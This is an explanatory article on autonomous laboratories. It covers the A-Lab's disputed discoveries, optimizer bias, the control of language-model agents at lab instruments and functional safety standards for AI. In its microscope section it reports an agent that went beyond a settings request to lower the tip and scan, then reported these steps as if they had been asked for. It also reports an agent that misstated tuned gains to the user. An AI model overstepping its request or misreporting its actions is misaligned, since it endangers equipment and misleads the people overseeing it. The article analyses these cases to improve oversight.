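The most common problem is that a known disordered material can be mistaken for a new ordered one. In an ordered compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, each metal has its own positions in the crystal, while in a disordered one the two metals occupy the same set of positions at random. The usual quantum-mechanical calculations need whole atoms in definite places, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. If a real material is disordered, the database may list an ordered version of it as an unknown compound.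 A laboratory that tries to make this compound may get the known disordered material instead, and the two can have nearly identical X-ray patterns.

Mg₃NiO₄, which the A-Lab produced only after people had reground and reheated the sample, illustrates this. The ordered structure should give a peak near 21.1°, but the measured pattern has none there. The spacing of the atoms also points to an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and the A-Lab's data file gives 4.203. If the width changes in proportion to the composition, the share of nickel is

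(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

This is close to the one quarter in the recipe, and chemists have studied such mixed crystals for years.

For some other targets, the scans could not have settled whether the A-Lab had made them. The peak that would reveal the ordering of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. Another target, a compound of tin, antimony and lead, had almost the same predicted pattern as a disordered relative of the ancient pigment Naples yellow.

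Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published plots, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. In several cases they show only that known materials explain a pattern about as well as the target does. This still undermines a claim of discovery, because anyone announcing a new compound has to rule out the known ones first.

People also contributed to the errors. When the automated refinement fitted badly, the A-Lab team analysed the pattern by hand and, if they suspected disorder, tried a disordered version of the target. This could improve the fit, but in most of these cases the disordered version was a known material.

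### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, responded in December 2023 with further evidence that the products contained the right elements. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a human could do a better refinement. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The new evidence answered only part of the criticism, because an ordered and a disordered crystal can contain the same elements in the same proportions, and a mixture of known compounds can match the target's overall composition.

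*Nature* published *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. They report that they dropped one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. They then re-analysed the patterns of the 40 remaining successes by hand and confirmed 36, while X-ray diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four. This lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that the critics examined. *Author Correction* also explains that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

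In the manual re-analysis, the A-Lab's own team checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the pattern, which was a better test than the original one. Reviewers assessed the re-analysis, but the team was checking its own results and used the same X-ray data.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, and it acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. The A-Lab can therefore count a known disordered compound as a success when its critics consider it a misidentification. The corrected paper no longer claims discovery, although a summary on PubMed Central's copy still mentions 41 novel compounds. The paper's weaker claim, that the A-Lab can often make a compound for which it has no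 recipe, is still useful.

### How a search pursues measurement errors

The A-Lab stopped working on a target as soon as the software reported a majority yield, so it tried again after a false failure but not after a false success. This made an occasional misread pattern more serious than in a survey of randomly chosen recipes, where it would do little harm.

Suppose the software wrongly reports success for 5% of failed recipes. If a target is impossible to make and the laboratory tries five recipes, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, provided the errors are independent. The A-Lab also records which compounds react with each other so that it can skip recipes that seem bound to fail, which can eliminate up to 80% of the possible recipes. If the software misreads a by-product, a wrong entry in this record could rule out a recipe that would have worked.

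The best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high, even if each score is right on average. Suppose 16 recipes all have a true yield of 50%, and the measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning recipe scores about 59%, which is 9 points too high. With four recipes, the overestimate would be about 5 points.

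This effect is known as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers candidates of differing quality. If the measurement errors are independent, it simplifies to

average overestimate = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard deviation of the measurement error, s is that of the true yields, and κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. If the true yields of the 16 recipes also vary by 5 points, the winner scores 62.5% on average, while its true yield is about 56%. Half of its apparent lead is noise.

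Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small test. The final score exceeded the accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

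In a laboratory, a fresh measurement of the winning recipe likewise removes the effect of random noise, on average, but not a systematic error. Suppose one of the 16 recipes produces only 20% of the target, plus a known compound that the software mistakes for it, so that every scan shows 80%. This error would raise the average over all the recipes by less than 4 points. But an optimizer that looks for the highest reading will choose this recipe almost every time, and its result will be 60 points too high.

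The A-Lab's confusion of ordered and disordered compounds was a systematic error of this kind. Running the network 100 times would not reliably reveal it, because every run used a network trained on the same simulated patterns. BCOOLER's ten networks had the same weakness. Similarly, a plant optimizer with a faulty sensor can settle on whatever conditions give the best reading.

### Checks outside the loop

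People still oversee the A-Lab, but most of their oversight would not catch a misread pattern. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, when a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient stops the work at night, a sleeping graduate student receives an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. People also improve the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test next. A misidentified compound triggers no alert because the experiment ends normally. The A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, so such errors can accumulate quickly.

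A blind check of a random sample would have been an easy way to find them. An expert would identify the compounds in some of the patterns without seeing the software's answers. If 4 of 40 results are doubtful, a sample of 10 has a 70% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 has a 95% chance. If the critics are right about the 24 compounds without evidence of ordering, three patterns drawn at random from their 36 would have had a 97% chance of including at least one. The expert would have to consider known alternatives, not just confirm that the target fits.

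The A-Lab's researchers now check far more than a sample of its results. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,035 reactions that the A-Lab carried out between pairs of ingredients. Experts reviewed every refinement and redid the wrong ones by hand. Two of them independently scored the quality of each result, and a third settled disagreements. This is a large improvement, but the review was not blind, because the experts started from the software's proposals. It is also slow, and Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory that has to wait for human analysis may be no faster than a traditional one.

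A second measurement method helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. X-ray diffraction reveals a material's structure but gives little direct information about its composition, so Leeman and colleagues want researchers to measure both in new materials. For example, the predicted diffraction pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel compound without calcium. Measuring the elements in individual grains could show whether calcium had entered the crystal. To find out whether two metals are ordered, researchers may need neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a newer A-Lab for air-sensitive materials, which combined X-ray diffraction with measurements of ionic conductivity on 352 samples. Conductivity measurements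 do not identify a compound, but they directly test the property the researchers were looking for.

Held-out standards test the software itself on samples of known composition that were not used to develop it. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Dara*, using 20 mixtures of commercial powders. Their program, Dara, lists all the combinations of compounds that fit a pattern well, instead of giving a single answer. Its top answer was right for all 20 mixtures after eight-minute scans and for 18 after two-minute scans. Jade, a widely used commercial program, got 18 and 16 right.

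With 95% confidence, 20 correct answers out of 20 rule out only error rates above about 14%, and mixtures of common ingredients are easier to identify than reaction products. In a harder test on 20 reaction products, Dara accounted for every peak in 15 patterns and a human expert did so in 16. However, the expert had used Dara's suggestions, and accounting for every peak does not prove that the compounds are right. Checking for the kind of error the A-Lab made requires a more specific test. Someone could submit a known disordered crystal of magnesium and nickel oxide as if it were an attempt at Mg₃NiO₄. If the software reported the ordered compound, the team would learn of the problem before publishing.

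Experiments that should fail can serve the same purpose. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, had an AI agent test conditions that it expected to fail as well as conditions that it expected to succeed. In 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, the agent found an abrupt temperature threshold for crystallization and a narrow range, 650 to 690 °C, in which the films grew best. A laboratory like the A-Lab could include recipes that lack an essential ingredient of the target material. If the software reported the target anyway, the cause would have to be a faulty measurement, a wrong interpretation or a contaminated sample.

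## Language-model agents at an atomic force microscope

The A-Lab's software chose recipes and temperatures, but people had programmed the steps that carried them out. A language-model agent can write those steps itself. It receives a request in ordinary language, looks up how the instrument works, writes a program and runs it. Engineers can limit the range of every setting a conventional optimizer chooses, but an agent that writes programs can issue any command the instrument accepts, in any order, unless something outside the agent prevents it.

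*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such agents operate a real microscope. An atomic force microscope moves a sharp tip across a surface and measures how the cantilever, the thin flexible strip that holds the tip, bends. A PID loop, like the one that heats the tank, raises and lowers the tip to keep the force steady. Poorly chosen gains spoil the image, and a careless approach to the surface can break the tip.

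### AILA and its 100 tasks

AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant) has a planner that passes each request to one of two agents, one that operates the microscope and one that analyses the data. The operating agent searches a collection of sample code, adapts what it finds and runs the result. If the program fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again, up to 20 times.

The benchmark, AFMBench, consists of 100 tasks, and AILA attempted each one three times. Easy tasks include withdrawing the tip and setting the image width to 200 nanometres. A harder task is to take an image with given PID gains, open the file and calculate the height of the highest point. Researchers checked the results in the microscope's own software and in AILA's logs.

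With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of four language models, AILA had a success rate of 65%. Its rate was 88% on tasks that required only the documentation, 33% on those that required only image analysis and 23% on those that combined the two. GPT-4o failed in 29% of individual attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 52%, Llama 3.3 in 61% and GPT-3.5 in 67%. Claude had beaten the other models in earlier tests of materials knowledge, but at the microscope it often gave the task to the wrong agent.

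Mandal and colleagues also conclude that several cooperating agents significantly outperform a single one, but their evidence is weak. On ten of the tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time with several agents and 58% with one. With three attempts per task, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the other models showed little difference between the two setups.

AILA could also complete longer experiments. In one, it measured friction on graphite at six forces and plotted the results, which took 39 steps and about five and a half minutes. In another, it tuned the microscope's PID gains over 45 images. The language model only decided to call a conventional search algorithm, which chose the gains.

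### Sleepwalking

In 17 of its 300 attempts, GPT-4o failed because it did not keep to its instructions. Mandal and colleagues call an agent's tendency to do more than the user asked "sleepwalking". An earlier version of the paper, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), includes the log of one case. A user asked AILA to change the cantilever type in the software, which is only a setting. The agent changed it, then looked up the code for approaching the surface, lowered the tip, looked up the code for scanning and took an image. Its final answer listed the setting change, the approach and the scan as if the user had requested all three. If the new cantilever had not yet been fitted or the wrong sample had been in place, the approach could have damaged the tip.

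Mandal and colleagues suspect that agents in such cases act from memory instead of following the request. AILA's standing instructions may have contributed. Their steps for capturing an image were to set the parameters, approach the tip "if directed to do so", and then scan. The agent apparently started with the first step and continued through the rest, ignoring the condition in the second. Lothar Wondraczek, one of the researchers, says in Körner's *The autonomous microscope* that automated laboratory processes have to do what is intended, not what happens to be usual.

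The team gave AILA documentation only for the microscope's general operations, such as moving the tip and choosing the scan area. They withheld it for critical operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They also allowed AILA to write new code only for image analysis and forbade it to install software. When a user asked it to install a Python library, it failed to do so, as intended.

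These restrictions would not have prevented the cantilever incident, because lowering the tip and scanning are general operations that AILA could perform without approval. Withholding documentation is also weaker than blocking a command. AILA's code executor runs any Python code it receives, so a model that generated the correct name of a critical function could still call it. A safety filter like those used in robotic laboratories could reliably block such a function, but it would probably allow the unrequested scan because each command was harmless by itself.

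A better safeguard would grant the agent only the permissions each request needs. If a user asked to change the cantilever type, the software could unlock that one setting and require a person's approval before moving the tip. Mandal and colleagues decided against human review because waiting for people would slow the laboratory down. But if the software had required approval only for actions outside the request, the 283 attempts in which GPT-4o did not overstep would have needed few interruptions.

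### Newer models and tests of safety knowledge

This study tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. There appear to be no published AFMBench scores for 2026 models. Such tests are hard to repeat. *ChemWorld* (2026) notes that samples, access to instruments and slow turnaround limit how often researchers can repeat physical experiments under matched conditions.

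More recent agents have worked for longer. *AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic system that ran titrations and weighed solids for up to eight hours without human intervention. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, agents planned and ran experiments on a quantum processor for hours and matched human experimenters at producing entangled states. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) reports on an agent that sets up X-ray experiments and changes course when necessary. These demonstrations are good evidence of what agents can do, but they don't measure how often agents do something nobody asked for.

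Tests of safety knowledge are easier to repeat. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and more than 3,000 open-ended tasks based on laboratory scenarios. The best of 19 models answered 86.55% of the text questions correctly, but none scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. In one example, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas while cardboard boxes are stacked nearby. One model's answer mentioned the obstructed exit and a possible spill but not the gas. These scores also come from models that have since been replaced.

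The closest thing to an update is *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a different test that uses 164 tasks recorded through a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models first answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the open-ended part, they had to find the hazards, explain the risk and plan what to do. For the two highest levels of danger, the right response was to stop and alert someone, or to refuse.

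| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Accuracy at the two highest danger levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 42% | 70% |
| o3 | 79% | 49% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 54% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 53% | 77% |

GPT-5.2 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o on the open-ended part but no higher on the most dangerous tasks. OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice result of the four models but the worst result on the most dangerous tasks. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write many of the tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. Stronger models have appeared since they published in March 2026, so the gap to human performance may have narrowed.

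A multiple-choice question reveals that there is a hazard and lists the possible answers. At a real bench, an agent has to notice the hazard while doing something else, often through a camera that shows only part of the scene. It also has to avoid errors over many steps. An agent that handles each step correctly 99% of the time would complete AILA's 39-step friction experiment without an error only 68% of the time, if the errors were independent. Sometimes the error does not come from a lack of knowledge. The agent that lowered the tip without being asked might well have answered correctly if someone had asked whether it should. *LABSHIELD* does not test for this either, because the models write plans that no robot carries out.

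### What agents may do without approval

AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, leaves the decision to run an experiment to people, and a person must verify the procedure first. Its agents turn a chemist's description into a procedure for a large liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026, *AutoLabs*). The agents ask questions, calculate amounts and check their own draft. Conventional software then translates the procedure into robot commands.

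The review is necessary because a plausible procedure can contain large errors. One test experiment called for a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate, which GPT-4o treated as the pure chemical. Reaching a concentration of 0.2% in a 500-microlitre sample takes 100 microlitres of the solution. With the pure chemical it would take only 1 microlitre, so the mistake would make the sample a hundred times too weak. In the version with several agents, switching to o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems in steps, reduced the errors in this experiment by 89%. But o3-mini also tended to split water additions into extra steps, against explicit instructions. This resembles sleepwalking, though it made the procedures less efficient rather than wrong.

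The benefit of human review depends on the reviewer's expertise. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that results improved significantly when an expert engineer worked with the system. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the resulting procedures were less accurate than those it produced when told to use its own judgement. Even the expert missed some errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. The robot has fully carried out two of the five test experiments, so most of the evidence concerns written procedures.

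Review also becomes harder as the number of experiments grows. PNNL (2026) expects automation to allow 5 to 10 times as many experiments as people could practically do by hand. For its wider programme of automated research, it plans checkpoints at which scientists confirm an agent's actions or conclusions before work continues. With so many procedures to approve, the checkpoints should focus on steps that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

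The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has gone further in replacing manual work. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) describes a visit to its autonomous laboratory, where robots have replaced lab benches. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder, recalled her surprise at first seeing a notebook entry "written by the model". Her remark shows that the model writes part of the record that people would use to check its work, so the laboratory also needs logs that come directly from the instruments. It remains unclear from her remark which experiments the model can start without approval.

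An agent can cause trouble without sending a command to a machine. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes a chemistry agent that looked into whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. It made a small error and kept going, so later steps rested on a wrong answer. A safety filter would have had nothing to block. The consequences of such an error depend on what the agent is allowed to do next. If it can only rank molecules for a chemist, the chemist has a chance to notice the error. If it can order a synthesis or drop a candidate by itself, the project may lose months before anyone looks at the original answer. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) is optimistic about automated science but warns that it could also "automate error".

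One remedy is to have the agent give its source for each fact, and to have separate software or a person check the facts on which an expensive or irreversible step depends. This fits a shift in the field that *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes, from asking whether a language model can operate a robot to asking whether the whole system can catch errors before they reach an experiment.

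### Explanations, wording and versions

Language models have advantages for oversight. A neural network that controls a valve produces only numbers, whereas a language-model agent can consult a manual, respond to an error message and describe its actions in words. In the cantilever case, AILA reported that it had lowered the tip and scanned, so anyone who read its answer could have spotted the problem. Fixed scripts are worse in this respect. At the Hein Lab, for example, a robot arm skipped an impossible move without reporting anything.

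An agent's description can also be wrong. In another log that Mandal and colleagues printed, the tuning software returned a proportional gain of about 177 and an integral gain of about 8,338, but the agent told the user that the best values were about 209 and 6,623. The printed log may combine two runs, but a user who copied the gains from the agent's summary would have set the microscope incorrectly. Users should take settings from the instrument's own record and use the agent's account to decide where to look in it.

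The agents' behaviour also changes with the wording of a request. Mandal and colleagues tried several versions of the friction task on GPT-4o. A detailed description and a numbered list of steps both worked. A version without the two code phrases that AILA's agents use to ask for help and to signal that they have finished led to only part of the experiment. A short version produced the wrong experiment, although that request was itself confusing because it specified 0.4-volt steps from 0.2 to 1.2 volts, which skip 1.2.

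The usual distinction between frozen and adaptive models is therefore not enough here, because a language model's behaviour can change with its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves and the conversation so far, even when its parameters stay fixed. PNNL's team noticed that their model lost track of its instructions as conversations grew longer. When they let one of AutoLabs' agents look up earlier procedures, the results improved in one configuration and got worse in another. Change control should cover the instructions, retrieved documents and conversation history as well as the model.

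Oversight also has to cover updates by the model's supplier. Mandal and colleagues give dated versions for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but they identify their best model only as GPT-4o, a name OpenAI has used for several successive versions. Someone repeating the test could not be sure of using the same version. A laboratory should specify the exact version in its contract or run the model on its own computers, and repeat its tests before switching versions. Draft European rules for medicine production would go further by excluding language models from critical uses.

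Repeating the tests gives only limited assurance. Even if a new version never exceeded its instructions in 300 AFMBench attempts, it could still do so in about 1% of similar tasks. At that rate, a laboratory that gave the agent 100 such tasks a day would see one unrequested action a day on average.

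## Functional safety standards for AI: from IEC 61508 to ISO/IEC TS 22440

Operators who give AI control of equipment in a plant or laboratory also have to decide whether the AI may be part of the system that stops the equipment in an emergency. Engineers use functional safety standards to make this decision. The most general is IEC 61508, which IEC 61511 adapts for process plants. The IEC wrote both for systems whose behaviour people specify in advance, and its committees are still working out how far a learned component can meet them.

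### How a safety function earns its SIL

IEC 61508 divides the work into phases, and each phase produces documents that the next one needs. For the heated tank, a hazard analysis first works out how the vessel could burst and how often. The resulting safety requirement is that the steam valve must shut within five seconds of the temperature reaching 80 °C, and may fail to do so on at most 5% of occasions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new software part, puts the validation plan before the design, so engineers decide how they will judge the software before they write it.

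Verification checks that the output of each phase meets its requirements, for example that the code compares the temperature with 80, not 81. Validation checks the finished system against the safety requirement, for example by heating the sensor and timing the valve. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for a check during training, so a model they call validated may never have had a safety validation.

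Anyone who wants to change the system after installation has to analyse the effects first, then go back to the earliest phase the change affects. Raising the trip point to 82 °C would reopen the hazard analysis, even though it changes only one number.

The evidence for a SIL has to cover hardware that breaks and designs that are wrong. Hardware breaks at random, at rates that engineers can estimate from experience. If a dangerous hidden fault arises at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the function every T hours, then

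average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

because the fault can arise at any time between two tests. With one such fault per million hours and a yearly test, the result is 0.0044, which is good enough for SIL 2. Suppose the tank has two independent channels, either of which can shut off the steam. The formula becomes (λT)²/3, and the probability drops to about 0.00003.

A systematic failure follows from a mistake in the design, manufacturing or procedures, and it recurs until someone corrects the mistake. If a programmer types 800 instead of 80, both channels miss every runaway. Nobody can look up a failure rate for such mistakes, so IEC 61508 prescribes methods for avoiding and finding them, such as reviews and structured tests, with more rigour at higher SILs. A function needs both a low enough hardware failure rate and software developed with the right methods.

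A trained network's errors are systematic. If the network misclassifies a certain kind of runaway as a sensor fault, it will do so whenever the same readings occur, and an identical copy on a second computer will make the same error. If one network misses 1% of runaways, two channels running identical copies will also miss 1%, regardless of the result of the hardware calculation.

### Why learning strains the method

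ISO and IEC examined the problem in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report's main point about verification is that training data replace a written specification. An engineer can trace the rule "shut the valve at 80 °C" to a few lines of code, but if a network has learned from thousands of recorded temperature curves, nobody can point to the part of it that handles a stuck steam valve.

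The same problem affects later corrections. In ordinary software, engineers try to keep protections against different hazards separate so they can test each one by itself. But if they add training examples of stuck valves to a neural network, its response to a failed cooling pump may also change. Testing is also less efficient because the network's structure does not correspond to that of the problem.

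TR 5469 also warns that continuous learning moves the behaviour away from what engineers tested. A model that keeps learning from normal operation gets little data on emergencies, so it may improve in routine conditions but not in emergencies. The warning about exploration applies directly to self-optimizing controllers. A controller that tries random process settings without proper separation from the dangerous process can pose at least as great a risk as a robot that explores its surroundings.

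### The 2010 tables and the third edition

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions AI in a table that rates software techniques by SIL. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the table rates AI-based fault correction as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself to run on whatever hardware still works, has the same ratings. A developer can still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify it and get the assessor's agreement.

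Taken literally, the entry covers AI that corrects faults in a running safety system, and offers little guidance on a network that was trained beforehand to recognize a runaway and then frozen. The post treats the entry as guidance on AI in general, and many engineers probably read it that way. Another part of the standard even suggests that AI could efficiently support supervision in diverse channels, which are built in different ways so that they are less likely to share a mistake.

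The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help revise IEC 61508, expects the standard's third edition to be published in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and voting on it and on the IEC draft of the general requirements closed on 13 November. The 2010 edition applies until the third is published.

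The new edition replaces the loose term "artificial intelligence" with software technology classes taken from TR 5469. According to the draft scope that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published for comment, the standard covers class I software by itself and class II only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. That sentence omits class III, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The IEC software part also adds requirements on regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change to check that nothing else broke. For a retrained network, regression testing is at least as important as testing the intended improvement.

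### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function. Its example classification then sorts these uses by how much influence the AI has on safety. The tank examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank | Can it learn in operation? |
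|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that shuts the steam valve | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Software that looks for faults in the trip's sensor | No |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A program that writes the trip's code | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A program that helps design a diagnostic display | No |
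| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An optimizer that changes how often the trip has to act | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A program that forecasts the energy bill | Yes |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. They can develop and review class I AI with existing standards. For class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

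The class depends on more than the label "machine learning". Suppose a training program derives this rule from old records of the tank:

trip if temperature + 3 × rate of change ≥ 80

with the rate in °C per minute. The rule trips at 74 °C if the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute. An engineer can also see that it fails to trip at 82 °C if the temperature is falling by 1 °C a minute, and can add a fixed limit at 80 °C. Because people can analyse and correct the rule completely, it can count as class I even though a computer learned it. A deep network with a million parameters may contain a similar flaw that nobody can find by reading it, so it is more likely to be class II or III. The conventional code that runs the network can still be class I.

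At levels A to C, class II needs additional requirements and class III has no accepted route. At level D, the existing standards are sufficient for all three classes because safety does not depend on how the AI behaves.

### An optimizer behind a trip, and a network that trips

Suppose the tank has a hard-wired trip with its own sensor and valve, and an optimizer that chooses the temperature setpoint. The optimizer is at level C rather than level D because, although it cannot change the trip, it can change how often the trip is needed. TR 5469 gives AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as its example of level C. In the earlier calculation, an optimizer that ran the tank hotter raised the number of runaways tenfold, which made the existing trip inadequate. At level C, the classification allows learning only during development. If the optimizer is also a class III network,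 there is no accepted way to assure it.

The owner can try to move the optimizer to level D. Level D requires control of the AI's behaviour as well as separation, so fixed limits in the DCS could cap the setpoint and how fast it changes. The risk analysis would then assume that the optimizer always uses the worst setting within those limits. If that setting causes one runaway a year, the trip has to meet SIL 2, as in the earlier calculation. With that trip in place, the owner can reasonably argue that the optimizer can no longer undermine the protection, even if it keeps learning. This argument depends on engineers finding the worst setting. BCOOLER, the cooling controller that retrained every day, would need a similar argument.

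The second example is a neural network that reads the tank's sensors and decides when to shut off the steam. It is at level A1 because it makes the safety decision. Its engineers must freeze it before installation. If it is class II, they must also show that additional methods compensate for gaps in the existing standards. If it is class III, it cannot be the safety function.

The network's level also depends on how much risk reduction the owner claims for it. Suppose the hard-wired trip meets the safety requirement alone, and the network can only add shutdowns. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. If the trip misses 1 runaway in 20 and the network independently misses 1 in 5, together they miss 1 in 100, but the owner claims only the trip's 1 in 20. The main drawback is false alarms. A network that checks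 the tank every minute and wrongly trips once in 100,000 checks would shut it down about five times a year, and every restart carries some risk.

### What TS 22440 would make binding

TR 5469 only describes risks and methods, so an assessor cannot fail a product for ignoring it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 would turn much of the same material into requirements. BSI's original proposal, *Artificial intelligence*, says the specification is needed because the general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the specification together.

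The project was originally a single document. In May 2024 it became three, and they have progressed as follows:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. ISO/IEC registered it on 6 May 2024. The German standards body began work on a national edition in February 2025, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*.
- Part 2 contains guidance. ISO/IEC registered it on the same day, and DIN is preparing a national edition of this part too.
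- Part 3 contains examples of application. A committee vote and comment period on it closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

None of the three parts appears to have been published by early December 2026. The scope of Part 1 keeps the three situations from TR 5469 and extends the third to include AI that helps verify safety functions. The extension matters for a language model that writes test cases, because a gap in its tests can leave a fault in the trip, just as an error in the code can.

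A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, but if the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps its draft wording, developers who want to claim a SIL for class II software will have to meet TS 22440. If that edition is published before TS 22440, they will have to work from drafts of the specification or agree on their own methods with an assessor.

### Can a learned component earn a SIL?

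Some engineers think a learned component can achieve a safety integrity level (SIL) if its developers produce enough evidence. Others would let it control the plant or advise people, but only with a conventional safety function in place as a safeguard. Class II is compatible with the first view, but only for models whose parameters are fixed.

Its supporters have to show that the data match the hazards. TR 5469 sets out four checks. Every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis needs data, the test data have to cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, and there has to be enough varied data. The results should stay the same when the input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant. For the tank, engineers would need curves for stuck valves, failed sensors and unexpected reactions, each at different fill levels and outdoor temperatures.

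The required failure probability determines how many runaways a test must include, assuming the network catches all of them. At 95% confidence, the tank's 5% limit requires 59 runaways, the weakest SIL 2 claim requires 299, and the weakest SIL 3 claim requires 2,995. Nobody would cause that many real runaways, so most of the tests would run in a simulator. If 1 in 20 real runaways begins in a way that the simulator leaves out, and the network misses all of those, those misses alone reach the tank's 5% limit, and more tests in the same simulator would not reveal them.

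For this reason, TR 5469 asks engineers to verify and validate the simulator too, and to compare it with physical tests. It calls the use of statistics for systematic failures relatively novel in functional safety. These statistics treat a systematic error as if it were random, which is justified only if the test cases are a fair sample of what the plant will encounter, and choosing that sample is harder than running the tests.

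The case for guarding learned components rests partly on simplicity. Analog Devices' post objects that AI is too complex and that non-deterministic behaviour is hard to accept in a safety system. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because a frozen network usually gives the same output for the same input. The post also predicts that the benefits of AI will become so great that the guidance might have to change.

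People who take this view have to show that a simple guard is enough. The guard needs a measurable limit, such as a temperature or pressure, and sensors that do not fail together with the controller's. It must also act before the damage occurs and be called on no more often than the risk analysis assumes. A tank usually meets these conditions. A mobile robot may have no single measurement that means "a person is in the way", and stopping for every object would make it useless. The proposal for TS 22440 mentions autonomous vehicles and mobile robots as areas where safety-critical AI is starting to appear. The two camps may disagree less than it seems, because they often have different machines in mind. For process plants, the evidence favours the guard, because engineers can test a temperature trip directly, while a network's SIL claim depends on a simulator.

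A human supervisor is a poor substitute for either kind of evidence. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know that the road is icy, cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over, which adds a risk that the automation had been avoiding.

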